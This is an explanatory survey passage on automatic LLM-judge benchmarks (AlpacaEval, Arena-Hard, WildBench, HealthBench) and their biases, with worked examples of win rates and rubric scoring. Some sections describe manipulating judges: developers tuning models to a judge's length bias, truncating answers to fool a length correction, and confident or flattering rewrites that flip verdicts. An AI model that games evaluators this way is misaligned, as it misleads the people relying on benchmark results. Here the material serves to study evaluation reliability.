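AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people asked a public demo of Alpaca, an early open chat model. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the fixed opponent and the judge. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the opponent's, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The judge sees each pair of answers once, in random order, so position bias should roughly even out over the 805 prompts, with half as many judgments as showing both orders would take. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training methods that uses the benchmark, reports that AlpacaEval's makers checked the automatic judge against 20,000 human annotations.

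The original version of AlpacaEval did not correct for length, because its makers had found that people also preferred longer answers. But once it became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's bias toward length far beyond what human preferences would justify. Dubois and colleagues showed how easy this was by changing one line of GPT-4 Turbo's instructions. The model's win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50% by definition. It rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked for concise answers.

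Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the anchor's. It starts with a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt x:

P(model beats anchor on x) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γₓ)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−u)), turns any number u into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The terms inside it are:

- θ, the difference in strength between the model and the anchor;
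- φ × tanh(d/s), the effect of length, where d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one;
- ψ × γₓ, the effect of the prompt, where γₓ measures how hard the prompt is for the anchor and ψ how much this matters for the tested model.

After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions over all 805 prompts:

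length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ × γₓ)

Suppose θ is −0.6, φ is 0.8, the prompt term is zero, and the model's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than the anchor's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, which cancels the model's disadvantage and gives it a raw win rate of about 50%. Without the length term, the prediction is logistic(−0.6), or about 35%. The regression can separate length from strength because the difference in length varies from prompt to prompt.

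Arena's style control, which came a few months later, uses the same idea but fits one length effect for the whole site. Dubois and colleagues fit the length effect, φ, separately for each model and keep the prompt difficulties fixed, so adding a model doesn't change any earlier score.

The correction considerably reduced the effect of the instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected score was 41.9% when told to be concise and 51.6% when told to be detailed. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the anchor's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models trained on preferences lost the most, which fits the suspicion that some developers had tuned their models to the judge's bias toward long answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a small improvement that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

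A length correction also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the anchor's and about as long. A plain regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9%, although the raw rate was 3.7%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

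### Arena-Hard and its prompts

AlpacaEval's own makers describe its prompts as relatively simple. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from harder prompts in Arena's logs, as they explain in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They began with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. A program sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The team dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. They then picked 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

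The filter is strict. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, only 18% had six or more of the seven qualities, and a prompt like "Yo, what up my brother" has none. By its makers' own measure, the filter also works. With the filtered prompts, the benchmark's ranking of 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.95 with Arena's, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for two random samples of 500 Arena prompts. But the filter moves the test away from open-ended requests, because its first criterion is that a prompt should ask for a specific output and leave no ambiguity. The selected prompts were mostly technical problem-solving and left out low-scoring topics such as advice on flirting by text message.

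The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the two models' answers with its own, corrects mistakes, considers helpfulness, relevance and concision, and picks one of five verdicts: A significantly better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. According to Yorke, a significant preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win.

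This weighting can change whether a model beats the anchor. Suppose a model's 1,000 verdicts against the anchor are 50 significant wins, 400 slight wins, 150 ties, 250 slight losses and 150 significant losses. Counted equally, these verdicts give the model a win rate of 52.5%. With the weights, the model gets 150 + 400 + 75 = 625 points and the anchor gets 450 + 250 + 75 = 775, so the model's score is 625/1,400, or 44.6%. The makers wanted serious failures to count for more, and they found that the weighting separated models better.

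Arena-Hard also fits a Bradley-Terry formula to the results. Since every comparison involves the anchor, the fit by itself only returns each model's weighted win rate. The fit changes the scores when the benchmark adds terms for length and formatting (style control), as Arena does. When the makers told Llama-3.1-70B to explain everything in detail, its score rose from 44.5% to 53.5% without style control but fell from 41.7% to 39.8% with it.

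The second version came out in 2025. Yorke describes its judge and the make-up of its hard prompts, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives scores for both of its parts:

| | v0.1 (2024) | v2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500, mostly technical | 500 hard prompts (253 coding, 247 mathematics) and 250 for creative writing |
| Anchor | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
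| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.5, or GPT-4.1 as an alternative |
| Style control | Added later | Part of the official setup |

The creative-writing prompts restore some of what the first filter removed. Because they have a separate anchor, a score of 60% on one part is not comparable with 60% on the other.

### How close the rankings come to Arena's

A benchmark can rank models correctly on average and still be too noisy to tell two of them apart. Li and colleagues therefore report separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They also report confidence agreement, the average score over the pairs that Arena can separate. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark separates it in the same order as Arena, −1 if it separates it in the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate it.

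They compared three benchmarks with Arena's English ranking of April 2024, using 20 leading models:

| Benchmark | Separability | Confidence agreement | Rank correlation | Kendall's tau | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.6% | 0.90 | 0.64 | $10 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.92 | 0.78 | $10 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.93 | 0.80 | $20 |

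MT-Bench separated only 43 of the 190 possible pairs of twenty models, while Arena-Hard separated 166. Arena itself separated 163, with more than 10,000 votes per model. Most of the differences behind MT-Bench's ranking were within the margin of error, even though its rank correlation looks almost as good as the others'.

A judge that was consistent about anything, even always picking the longer answer, could produce high separability. Tau is a better measure of whether a benchmark ranks models in the same order as Arena. Arena-Hard's tau of 0.80 means that it ordered about 19 of the 190 pairs differently from Arena, compared with about 34 for MT-Bench.

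To get the "98.6%" in their abstract, Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard with Arena's votes on hard English prompts only and applied style control to both, which raised tau to 0.94. This is a fair test of whether the judge can stand in for Arena's voters on similar prompts, but it is weaker evidence of how people would rank the models on everything else they ask.

These figures also depend on which models are in the sample. The length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.98 in its makers' test and 0.92 here. This is probably in part because the first test covered 38 models and the second covered only 20 leading ones, which are harder to rank. All the figures in the table come from Arena-Hard's makers, several of whom also built Arena.

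In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting point, then collected blind human votes on the results. Of the 20 benchmarks they ran, the chat benchmarks with a model judge tracked the human ratings best. WildBench, which uses requests from real users, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with those ratings. The ratings came from only 795 votes, but they suggest that the agreement seen in 2024 also holds for newer models.

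### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may show self-preference, favouring answers written by itself or by models from the same developer. This is a serious worry for AlpacaEval, where one model is both anchor and judge. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge might rate its own answers highly because they are better. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared the judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the other two also favoured some rival models. The researchers concluded that their data could not show whether the judges had a self-preference.

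Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the post that launched Arena-Hard, replaced the GPT-4 Turbo judge with Claude 3 Opus. The scores of three Claude models rose by 11 to 17 points, but those of Yi-34B and Starling-7B, from other developers, rose by 22 or more. Part of the reason was that Opus rarely rated an answer "significantly better", even when it had identified an error. Such leniency pulls scores towards 50%, which could explain why Yi-34B rose from 23.1% to 46.6%. It doesn't explain why Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 46.8% to 63.6%, or why Opus itself moved further above 50%. The Claude judge evidently favoured something in the Claude models' answers, perhaps because the models share a standard for what makes an answer good. On one coding question, for instance, Opus might choose the more educational answer and GPT-4 Turbo the more practical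 one.

Self-preference doesn't always change the ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Opus and 45.5% when it judged itself. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but the models were fairly far apart. A gain of 13 points would easily reorder models that are closer together.

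One remedy is a panel of judges from different developers. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) averaged the scores of three small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the panel's ranking had a tau of 0.78 with Arena's, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Arena's voters ranked it fourth. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. With the nine models the paper lists, however, the difference in tau means that the panel agreed with Arena on only two more pairs out of 36 than GPT-4 did. The researchers work at Cohere, which makes Command R.

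Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges and got a rank correlation of 0.97 with Arena, against 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo alone. They report that this also reduced self-preference. GPT-4 Turbo alone had placed OpenAI's models 0.6 ranks too high on average and Anthropic's 0.8 too low. The pair placed OpenAI's models 0.4 too low and Anthropic's 0.4 too high, so the average errors were smaller but in the opposite direction, and Claude 2.1 ended up three places too high. Averaging can cancel biases that differ between judges, but not biases they all share, such as a bias toward long answers.

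### Current use

Arena-Hard v2.0 is the most visible of these benchmarks in 2026. Huang and colleagues used its English prompts alongside WildBench v2, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* used both of its parts to test models after training. In January 2026, *SP^2DPO*, a paper on preference training, still used the original Arena-Hard judge's instructions. AlpacaEval has also lasted. In September 2025, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* ran it with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the anchor, nearly two years after that model came out. Old anchors and judges cause problems as models improve.

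Yorke tested how repeatable the current setup is. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the o3-mini anchor to the 500 hard prompts three times, with the same instructions. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Between any two runs, the result (win, loss or tie) changed on about 21% of prompts, but most of the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of the anchor.

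Changing the judge had a similar effect. In an earlier run, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the overall score by only 0.2 points but changed the outcome on 38% of prompts. The average over 500 prompts is therefore much more dependable than any single verdict, and the defenders need only the average to rank models. A single verdict would be a poor basis for deciding which of two answers is better.

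Even the average score is less reliable when models are close. Using Arena-Hard's own scoring and its published results for 27 other models, Yorke found that GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three identical runs. A developer whose new version scores a point higher than the old one would have to run the benchmark several times to know whether the gain is real, which is affordable at these prices.

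## The case for scoring each answer on its own

Defenders of absolute scoring prefer to grade each answer by itself mainly because a comparison has a winner even when every answer is bad. Suppose a company is considering five chat models to answer customers' medical questions. If the best one earns only 30% of the available points, the company can decide to use none of them.

Absolute scoring also works for a system with no obvious rival. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) graded the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, using criteria that physicians had written for more than 3,400 health questions. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points and did better on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%). Where the physicians had anticipated a particular false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it. A win rate against another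 search engine would not have measured how accurate or complete the summaries were, or how often they made such claims.

Scoring each answer on its own also takes about half as many judgements as comparing it with an anchor in both orders. Adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. That is also true with an anchor, but anchors become outdated, and replacing one means repeating every comparison. Because the judge sees only one answer at a time, it can't favour whichever came first.

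### From one grade to written criteria

In the simplest form of absolute scoring, a judge gives each answer a number from 1 to 10, as in MT-Bench's single-answer mode. The judge has to decide what a 7 means. One judge may take off points for a stiff tone and another only for factual errors, and readers can't tell which from the number.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes two ways of making the standard explicit. An analytic rubric splits quality into dimensions, and the judge grades each one. For the note to a noisy neighbour, the dimensions might be clarity and tone. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the note asks for less music. The judge answers them, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

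Such questions are easy to write badly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a model instructions for writing them. Each question should cover a single criterion, have a clear line between pass and fail, and concern what this particular user asked for. The instructions forbid words like "good" and "high-quality", which judges can't apply consistently.

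A mathematical argument also supports writing new criteria for each prompt. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, the resulting scores have zero correlation with at least one standard of quality. This is a worst-case result, so a fixed list might still do well on the requests people actually make. But a general list could fail because a criterion such as "has a strong opening", which is sensible for a short story, is useless for a weekly dinner plan.

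### WildBench: a checklist for every prompt

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave each prompt in *WildBench* its own checklist and used it both to score answers individually and to compare them in pairs. They started with a million conversations between people and chatbots and removed very short, very long, toxic, non-English and near-duplicate requests. They then had three models rate the difficulty of the rest and dropped those that all three rated easy. Human reviewers cut a random sample of 1,500 of the remaining requests to 1,024 tasks, some of which include earlier turns of the conversation.

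GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists, which have 5 to 10 questions each, and people reviewed them. One user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist for this prompt includes questions about the length, language, data and Indian references.

For the absolute score, called WB-Score, GPT-4 Turbo reads one answer with the checklist, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and grades it from 1 to 10. Under the instructions, a 3 or 4 means that the answer gives no meaningful help, a 5 or 6 that it is fair but has problems such as factual errors, and a 7 or 8 that it is good but could be better. No formula connects the checklist to the grade, so the grade depends on how much weight the judge gives to a missing Indian reference. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from each grade, so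 that a borderline answer counts as zero, and double the result. The leaderboard shows the average on a scale up to 100, where an average grade of 8 becomes 60.

The pairwise measure, WB-Reward, compares each answer with those of three anchor models of different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat. An answer gets 1 point if it is much better than the anchor's, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. Multiplied by 100, GPT-4o's average scores were 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Haiku and 59.3 against Llama. Its WB-Reward is the mean of the three, 35.7.

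WB-Reward also has an optional length rule, which turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer. Setting K to 500 gave the best match with human rankings. At that setting, a slight win by an answer 600 characters longer earns nothing, while a clear win still earns the full point. The rule is much simpler than AlpacaEval's regression but cruder, since a slight win by an answer 499 characters longer keeps its half point.

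Lin and colleagues compared these measures with Arena's ranking of 14 models on hard English prompts. Kendall's tau was 0.85 for WB-Score, 0.91 for WB-Reward and 0.89 for Arena-Hard. Of the 91 pairs of models, WB-Score therefore ordered about seven differently from Arena, WB-Reward about four and Arena-Hard about five. The paper's abstract reports a higher correlation for WB-Score (0.95) than for Arena-Hard (0.91), but those figures cover only the top six models. Removing the checklists modestly reduced the correlation between WB-Score and Arena, from 0.925 to 0.905.

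WB-Score took ten minutes and cost $5 per model, while WB-Reward cost three to four times as much. A developer who tests a model every day might well accept a few more pairs of models ranked in the wrong order at that price.

### HealthBench: points for every criterion

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics instead of an overall grade from the judge. Its 5,000 health conversations cover both patients and clinicians, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that 262 physicians took part and that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria.

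Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from Agnoli and colleagues, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The questions in their study had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid.

A model grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Searching for keywords would not be enough, because an answer can meet a criterion in other words or by implication. The score is then

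(points for positive criteria met − penalties for negative criteria met) / (total positive points available)

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100%. Penalties can push a score below zero. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on clinical evidence that follows HealthBench's scoring, counts any negative score as zero, so an answer that contains only harmful advice scores the same as a blank one.

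### A worked example

In the example of the neighbour's music, the user wants a two-sentence message, and a model writes: "Sam, your music is too loud at night, so turn it down. If I hear it again, I'm calling the landlord." The table shows the results of a four-item rubric for this note, the original note to Sam ("could you turn the music down after ten? The baby wakes up"), and the altered copy that asks Sam to turn the music up.

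| Criterion | Points | Landlord note | Original note | "Music up" note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for less music at night | +5 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Mentions how the music affects the sender's household | +3 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Has exactly two sentences | +2 | Met | Met | Met |
| Threatens the neighbour | −4 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 30% | 100% | 50% |

The landlord note earns 5 points for the request and 2 for its length, then loses 4 for the threat. Its total is 3 out of a possible 10, or 30%. Readers can see from the verdicts what to fix. Removing the threat would raise the score to 70%, and also mentioning the baby would raise it to 100%.

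The last column shows a weakness of simply adding up points. The altered note asks for the opposite of what the user wants, yet it scores higher than the landlord note because it still mentions the baby and has two sentences. Addition treats the criteria as independent, but the explanation is worthless if the request is wrong. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports the same problem in real rubrics, where one criterion often matters only if an answer has met another. A better rubric would give no other points unless the note makes the right request. Even so, the altered note's score of 50% is more sensible than the 0.93 it gets from ROUGE-1.

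### What a guide can restore

A rubric partly replaces the missing reference answer by specifying some of what a good answer should contain, without fixing its wording. The note about headphones, which scored at or near zero when the note to Sam was the reference answer, would also get 100% on the rubric above. But the rubric doesn't show which note is better, and a user might well prefer one.

Another approach is to show the judge a human-written answer as a guide, without expecting other answers to match it. Zheng and colleagues had already found that a worked solution helped GPT-4 judge mathematics. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 438 prompts in 11 categories, from brainstorming to summarisation. The judges in that test compared pairs of answers, and the HREF benchmark compares each model's answers with those of a single anchor, but a judge that grades one answer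 at a time could use the same kind of guide.

Four people judged each of 1,752 pairs. The researchers then measured how often a model judge agreed with the most common verdict among three of the four. Access to the human-written answer raised GPT-4's agreement from 59.4% to 62.6% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 66.2% to 67.9%. The fourth person agreed with that verdict 67.0% of the time. The smallest judge did worse with the human-written answer, perhaps because it was not capable enough to use it.

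The benefit also depended on the task. For Llama-3.1-70B, agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text, and from 64.1% to 70.3% on generating text, such as a poem about tacos. It fell from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming. Good brainstorming answers can differ widely, so one person's list may not help much in judging another.

Human-written answers made better guides than model-written ones, even though the judges strongly preferred the model-written answers when asked to choose between the two.

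### How well rubric graders agree with experts

OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader against physicians, and Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 randomly chosen examples that physicians had graded. They used macro-F1, which averages how accurately a grader identifies the criteria an answer meets and how accurately it identifies those the answer doesn't meet, with 1 being a perfect match. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, while the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

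The grader did about as well as a physician at this task, but physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met even a specific criterion. Written criteria leave a grader less to decide, but the decision is still partly subjective.

Evidence from school mathematics is less encouraging. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four recent models mark 224 exam answers by high-school students, using a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. The best model gave exactly the expert's mark on 37.9% of the answers and was off by two points or more on 26.3%. GPT-5.2 was off by that much on 41.1%. On a sample of 50 answers, a second human marker gave exactly the expert's mark 82% of the time and was never off by two points or more. In a review of Gemini 3 Pro's large errors, the most common problem was how it weighed students' mistakes, often by giving partial credit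 for reasoning that wasn't there.

Chat benchmarks grade text written by models, though, and the graders did better on such text. When Mao and colleagues had models write solutions to the same problems, Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark on 67.6% of them, compared with 37.7% for the students' answers. It still gave the wrong mark to about a third of the models' solutions. The gap between the two results also suggests that a grader that does well on model-written text may do worse on text written by people.

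### Bunched grades

A model that grades answers from 1 to 10 tends to use only part of the scale. The following results come from Lin and colleagues, with the average grades worked out from WB-Score:

| Model | Average grade | WB-Score | WB-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 65.3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 8.2 | 64.7 | 34.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.2 | 63.1 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.0 | 60.4 | 21.0 |
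| Llama-2-7B | 6.4 | 27.6 | −48.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.3 | 6.2 | −74.1 |

Gemma-2B came last of 40 models and usually lost to all three anchors, but its average grade falls in the band for "fair" answers. At the top, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were only about a tenth of a grade apart. They were 15.6 points apart on WB-Reward, and Arena's voters put GPT-4o 61 points ahead, which corresponds to a win rate of about 59%. People therefore noticed a difference that was barely visible in the grades. Multiplying the grades to get WB-Score makes the gap look larger but adds no information.

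Yes-or-no criteria can bunch scores as well. Once two answers meet every criterion, the rubric can't separate them, however much better one of them is. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones well but lose precision between good and excellent ones. The usual remedy is to make the test harder. OpenAI published results for the same seven models, all from 2024 and 2025, on three versions of HealthBench:

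| Version | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus (criteria that at least two physicians validated) | 82.6% | 92.8% |
| Full benchmark | 32.0% | 59.8% |
| Hard (challenging conversations) | 0.0% | 31.6% |

The scores on the Consensus version span only about 10 points, compared with 28 on the full benchmark and 32 on the Hard version. An "absolute" score also depends heavily on the test. In the table, GPT-4o scored 0% on the Hard version, 32% on the full benchmark and at least 82.6% on Consensus. A score of 32% is a share of the points the test's makers chose to offer, so it can show that a model is poor at answering health questions only if their standard is reasonable.

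### Shifting scales

The scale also depends on the grader. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, compared GPT-5.1 with a judge that its makers had calibrated to physicians' decisions. GPT-5.1 was stricter and marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models. The two judges' scores were strongly related, but they ranked some models differently.

A grader's strictness matters less in a pairwise test because it affects both answers. With absolute scores, a change of grader can look like a change in the models. If a developer moves from GPT-4.1 to a stricter grader, a new model may appear worse than its predecessor even if it is better. The only sure way to compare the two models is to regrade the old answers with the new grader. Developers can therefore add a new model without regrading the old ones only if they keep the same grader.

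### What rubrics cost and leave out

Detailed rubrics require many judgements. Grading one model on all of HealthBench means checking tens of thousands of criteria, while Arena-Hard requires 1,000 judgements. Writing the criteria costs more than checking them. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, one benchmark of long professional tasks took more than ten hours of expert time per task.

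Models can write rubrics much more cheaply than people can, but the results are worse. In one test that the survey describes, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. The model-written rubrics mostly covered features such as format and length, and often left out whether an answer was feasible or safe. In another test, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% of the time with a carelessly generated one.

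Expert rubrics also have critics. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the points by hand, with no stated reason why one criterion should count for more than another. GAPS derives its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, so they can be traced to a source. This method can't be used for tasks that have no official guidelines, such as writing to a neighbour.

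A rubric's author cannot foresee every mistake. If the landlord note had falsely claimed that the police were already on their way, the four-item rubric would not have deducted any points. Rubrics with many positive criteria also tend to reward long answers, because each additional detail may earn credit. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, adjusts its scores for length.

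Length may also matter when researchers use a rubric to compare models with people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' own answers on HealthBench in April 2025. A doctor's brief, correct reply may miss many criteria that a long model answer meets, so this result doesn't show that the models give better medical care.

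The cost helps explain why rubrics have spread most in professional fields, where mistakes have serious consequences. Of 28 rubric benchmarks listed in the 2026 survey, ten cover professional work and only five are general. Of those five, two evaluate rubrics and judges instead of chat models, and a third tests logical reasoning. On XpertBench, a 2026 benchmark in the professional group with tasks from seven fields, the best model succeeded only 66% of the time. For everyday chat, researchers still use WildBench, as Huang and colleagues did in their 2026 study, but no rubric benchmark has become a standard ranking as Arena has.

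### The order of the options

Showing a judge one answer at a time removes the usual position bias, but the judge may still be biased by the order of the grades in its rubric. When a rubric describes each grade from 1 to 5, the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of those descriptions matters. They had six open-weight models grade the same texts ten times, rearranging the five descriptions so that each appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by the order would choose the description in each position 20% of the time.

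Most judge models favored options based on their position in the list. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias. The bias remained when the scale had only two options. When a prompt asked for grades on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also changed the grades.

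These shifts can change which answer wins. On prompts with several candidate answers, reordering the options alone changed the top-scoring answer in 15% to 41% of cases. Xu and colleagues recommend grading each answer several times with the options in random order and averaging the grades. For strongly biased judges, this also improved agreement with human ratings, and three orderings gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did. But three orderings require three judgements per answer, more than a comparison with one anchor requires.

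## Whether comparing or scoring gives more reliable judgements

Several teams in 2025 and 2026 had the same judge both compare and score the same answers, then checked the judgements against a known result. Their findings seem to conflict. Scoring was more reliable when researchers gave the worse answer a confident tone. Comparing was usually more reliable with weak judges, and it was better at distinguishing models that had all answered correctly. Much of the conflict arises because a judge comparing two nearly equal answers almost always picks a winner, while a judge scoring them separately often gives both the same grade.

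Making a judge pick a winner can make its judgements more or less reliable, depending on how it chooses between equally good answers. Suppose model A's answers are better than model B's on 10 prompts out of 100 and equally good on the other 90. A judge that scores accurately produces 10 wins and 90 ties, so A's win rate is 55%, counting each tie as half a win. A judge that compares and never calls a tie has to choose on those 90 prompts for some reason other than quality. If it splits them evenly, A still gets about 55 wins. But if it prefers B's style on 60% of them, A gets only 36 + 10 = 46 wins and falls behind, and if it prefers A's style that often, A gets 54 + 10 = 64.

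### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise*, tested whether changes in style sway judges more when they compare answers or when they score them. They took pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions from six models and recorded which answer each of four open-weight judges preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in a more confident, more elaborate or more flattering style, and instructed it to keep the facts and the errors. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

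The rewrites flipped about 35% of preferences when the judges compared answers, and about 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7. Larger judges did not reliably flip less often. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judge flipped on 37.8% of comparisons and the 3-billion-parameter one on 32.8%, while the smaller of the two Qwen judges flipped more often than the larger.

Some of these flips may be reasonable. Making a rude note to a neighbour more polite improves it, and MT-Bench includes writing and roleplay questions where tone is part of the quality. Confidence, elaborate vocabulary and flattery have little in common, yet they produced almost identical flip rates for comparing (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%). Some answers may therefore have won simply because a stronger model had rewritten them.

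A second experiment avoids this problem by using rules that a program can check. One prompt, for example, asks how to pay taxes and requires exactly three paragraphs, three given keywords and bullet points in one paragraph. Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and told the judges to assess only the formatting. Judges could identify the better answer by either comparing or scoring, especially when the other answer broke several rules. Making the worse answer sound confident hardly changed the accuracy of scoring, but it made comparing much less accurate, mostly when that answer broke only one or two rules.

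### How much of the gap comes from ties

The researchers also paired answers that both followed every rule, so that the right verdict was a tie. The judges could call a tie when comparing, but they rarely did:

| Share of ties | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When scoring | 84.6% | 86.5% | 93.2% | 88.0% |
| When comparing | 2.4% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 7.3% |

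Scoring was clearly more accurate on these pairs, but its tendency to tie also makes it look steadier in the flip test than it is. Suppose a judge gives two answers a 5 and a 6, and rewriting the first answer in a confident tone raises its score to 6. The result is now a tie, which doesn't count as a flip, even though the tone added a full point. A comparing judge swayed by the same amount might well change its verdict.

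A pair that tied before the rewrite has no losing answer to rewrite. If the researchers left such pairs out, the scoring test included only pairs with a clear gap, while the comparing test included many near-equal pairs, in which a small shift in judgement is enough to change the winner.

If a share t of the scored pairs ended in a tie, the flip rate among the rest was 9%/(1 − t). For comparing, with perhaps 5% ties, the equivalent rate is 35%/0.95, or about 37%. Ties would therefore explain the whole difference only if they made up roughly 76% of the scored pairs. That seems unlikely on MT-Bench, where the pairs include models as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. Even if half the scored pairs were ties, scoring would flip in only 18% of the remaining cases, about half the rate for comparing.

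Ties might explain even less than that. The paper describes the score both as a whole number and as an average weighted by the judge's probability for each grade, and such averages would seldom tie. Ties can't explain the result of the formatting experiment, because a tie would have counted as a failure to pick the better answer. So part of scoring's advantage is real, though the ratio of 35 to 9 probably exaggerates it.

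However, scores can be harder to manipulate than comparisons and still rank models poorly. Tripathi and colleagues also built leaderboards of the six models using each method, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more confident. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B climbed considerably on the comparison leaderboard, while the scoring leaderboard changed less. But even before the change, the scoring leaderboard had placed GPT-4 in its bottom three, below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model.

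### Questions with known answers

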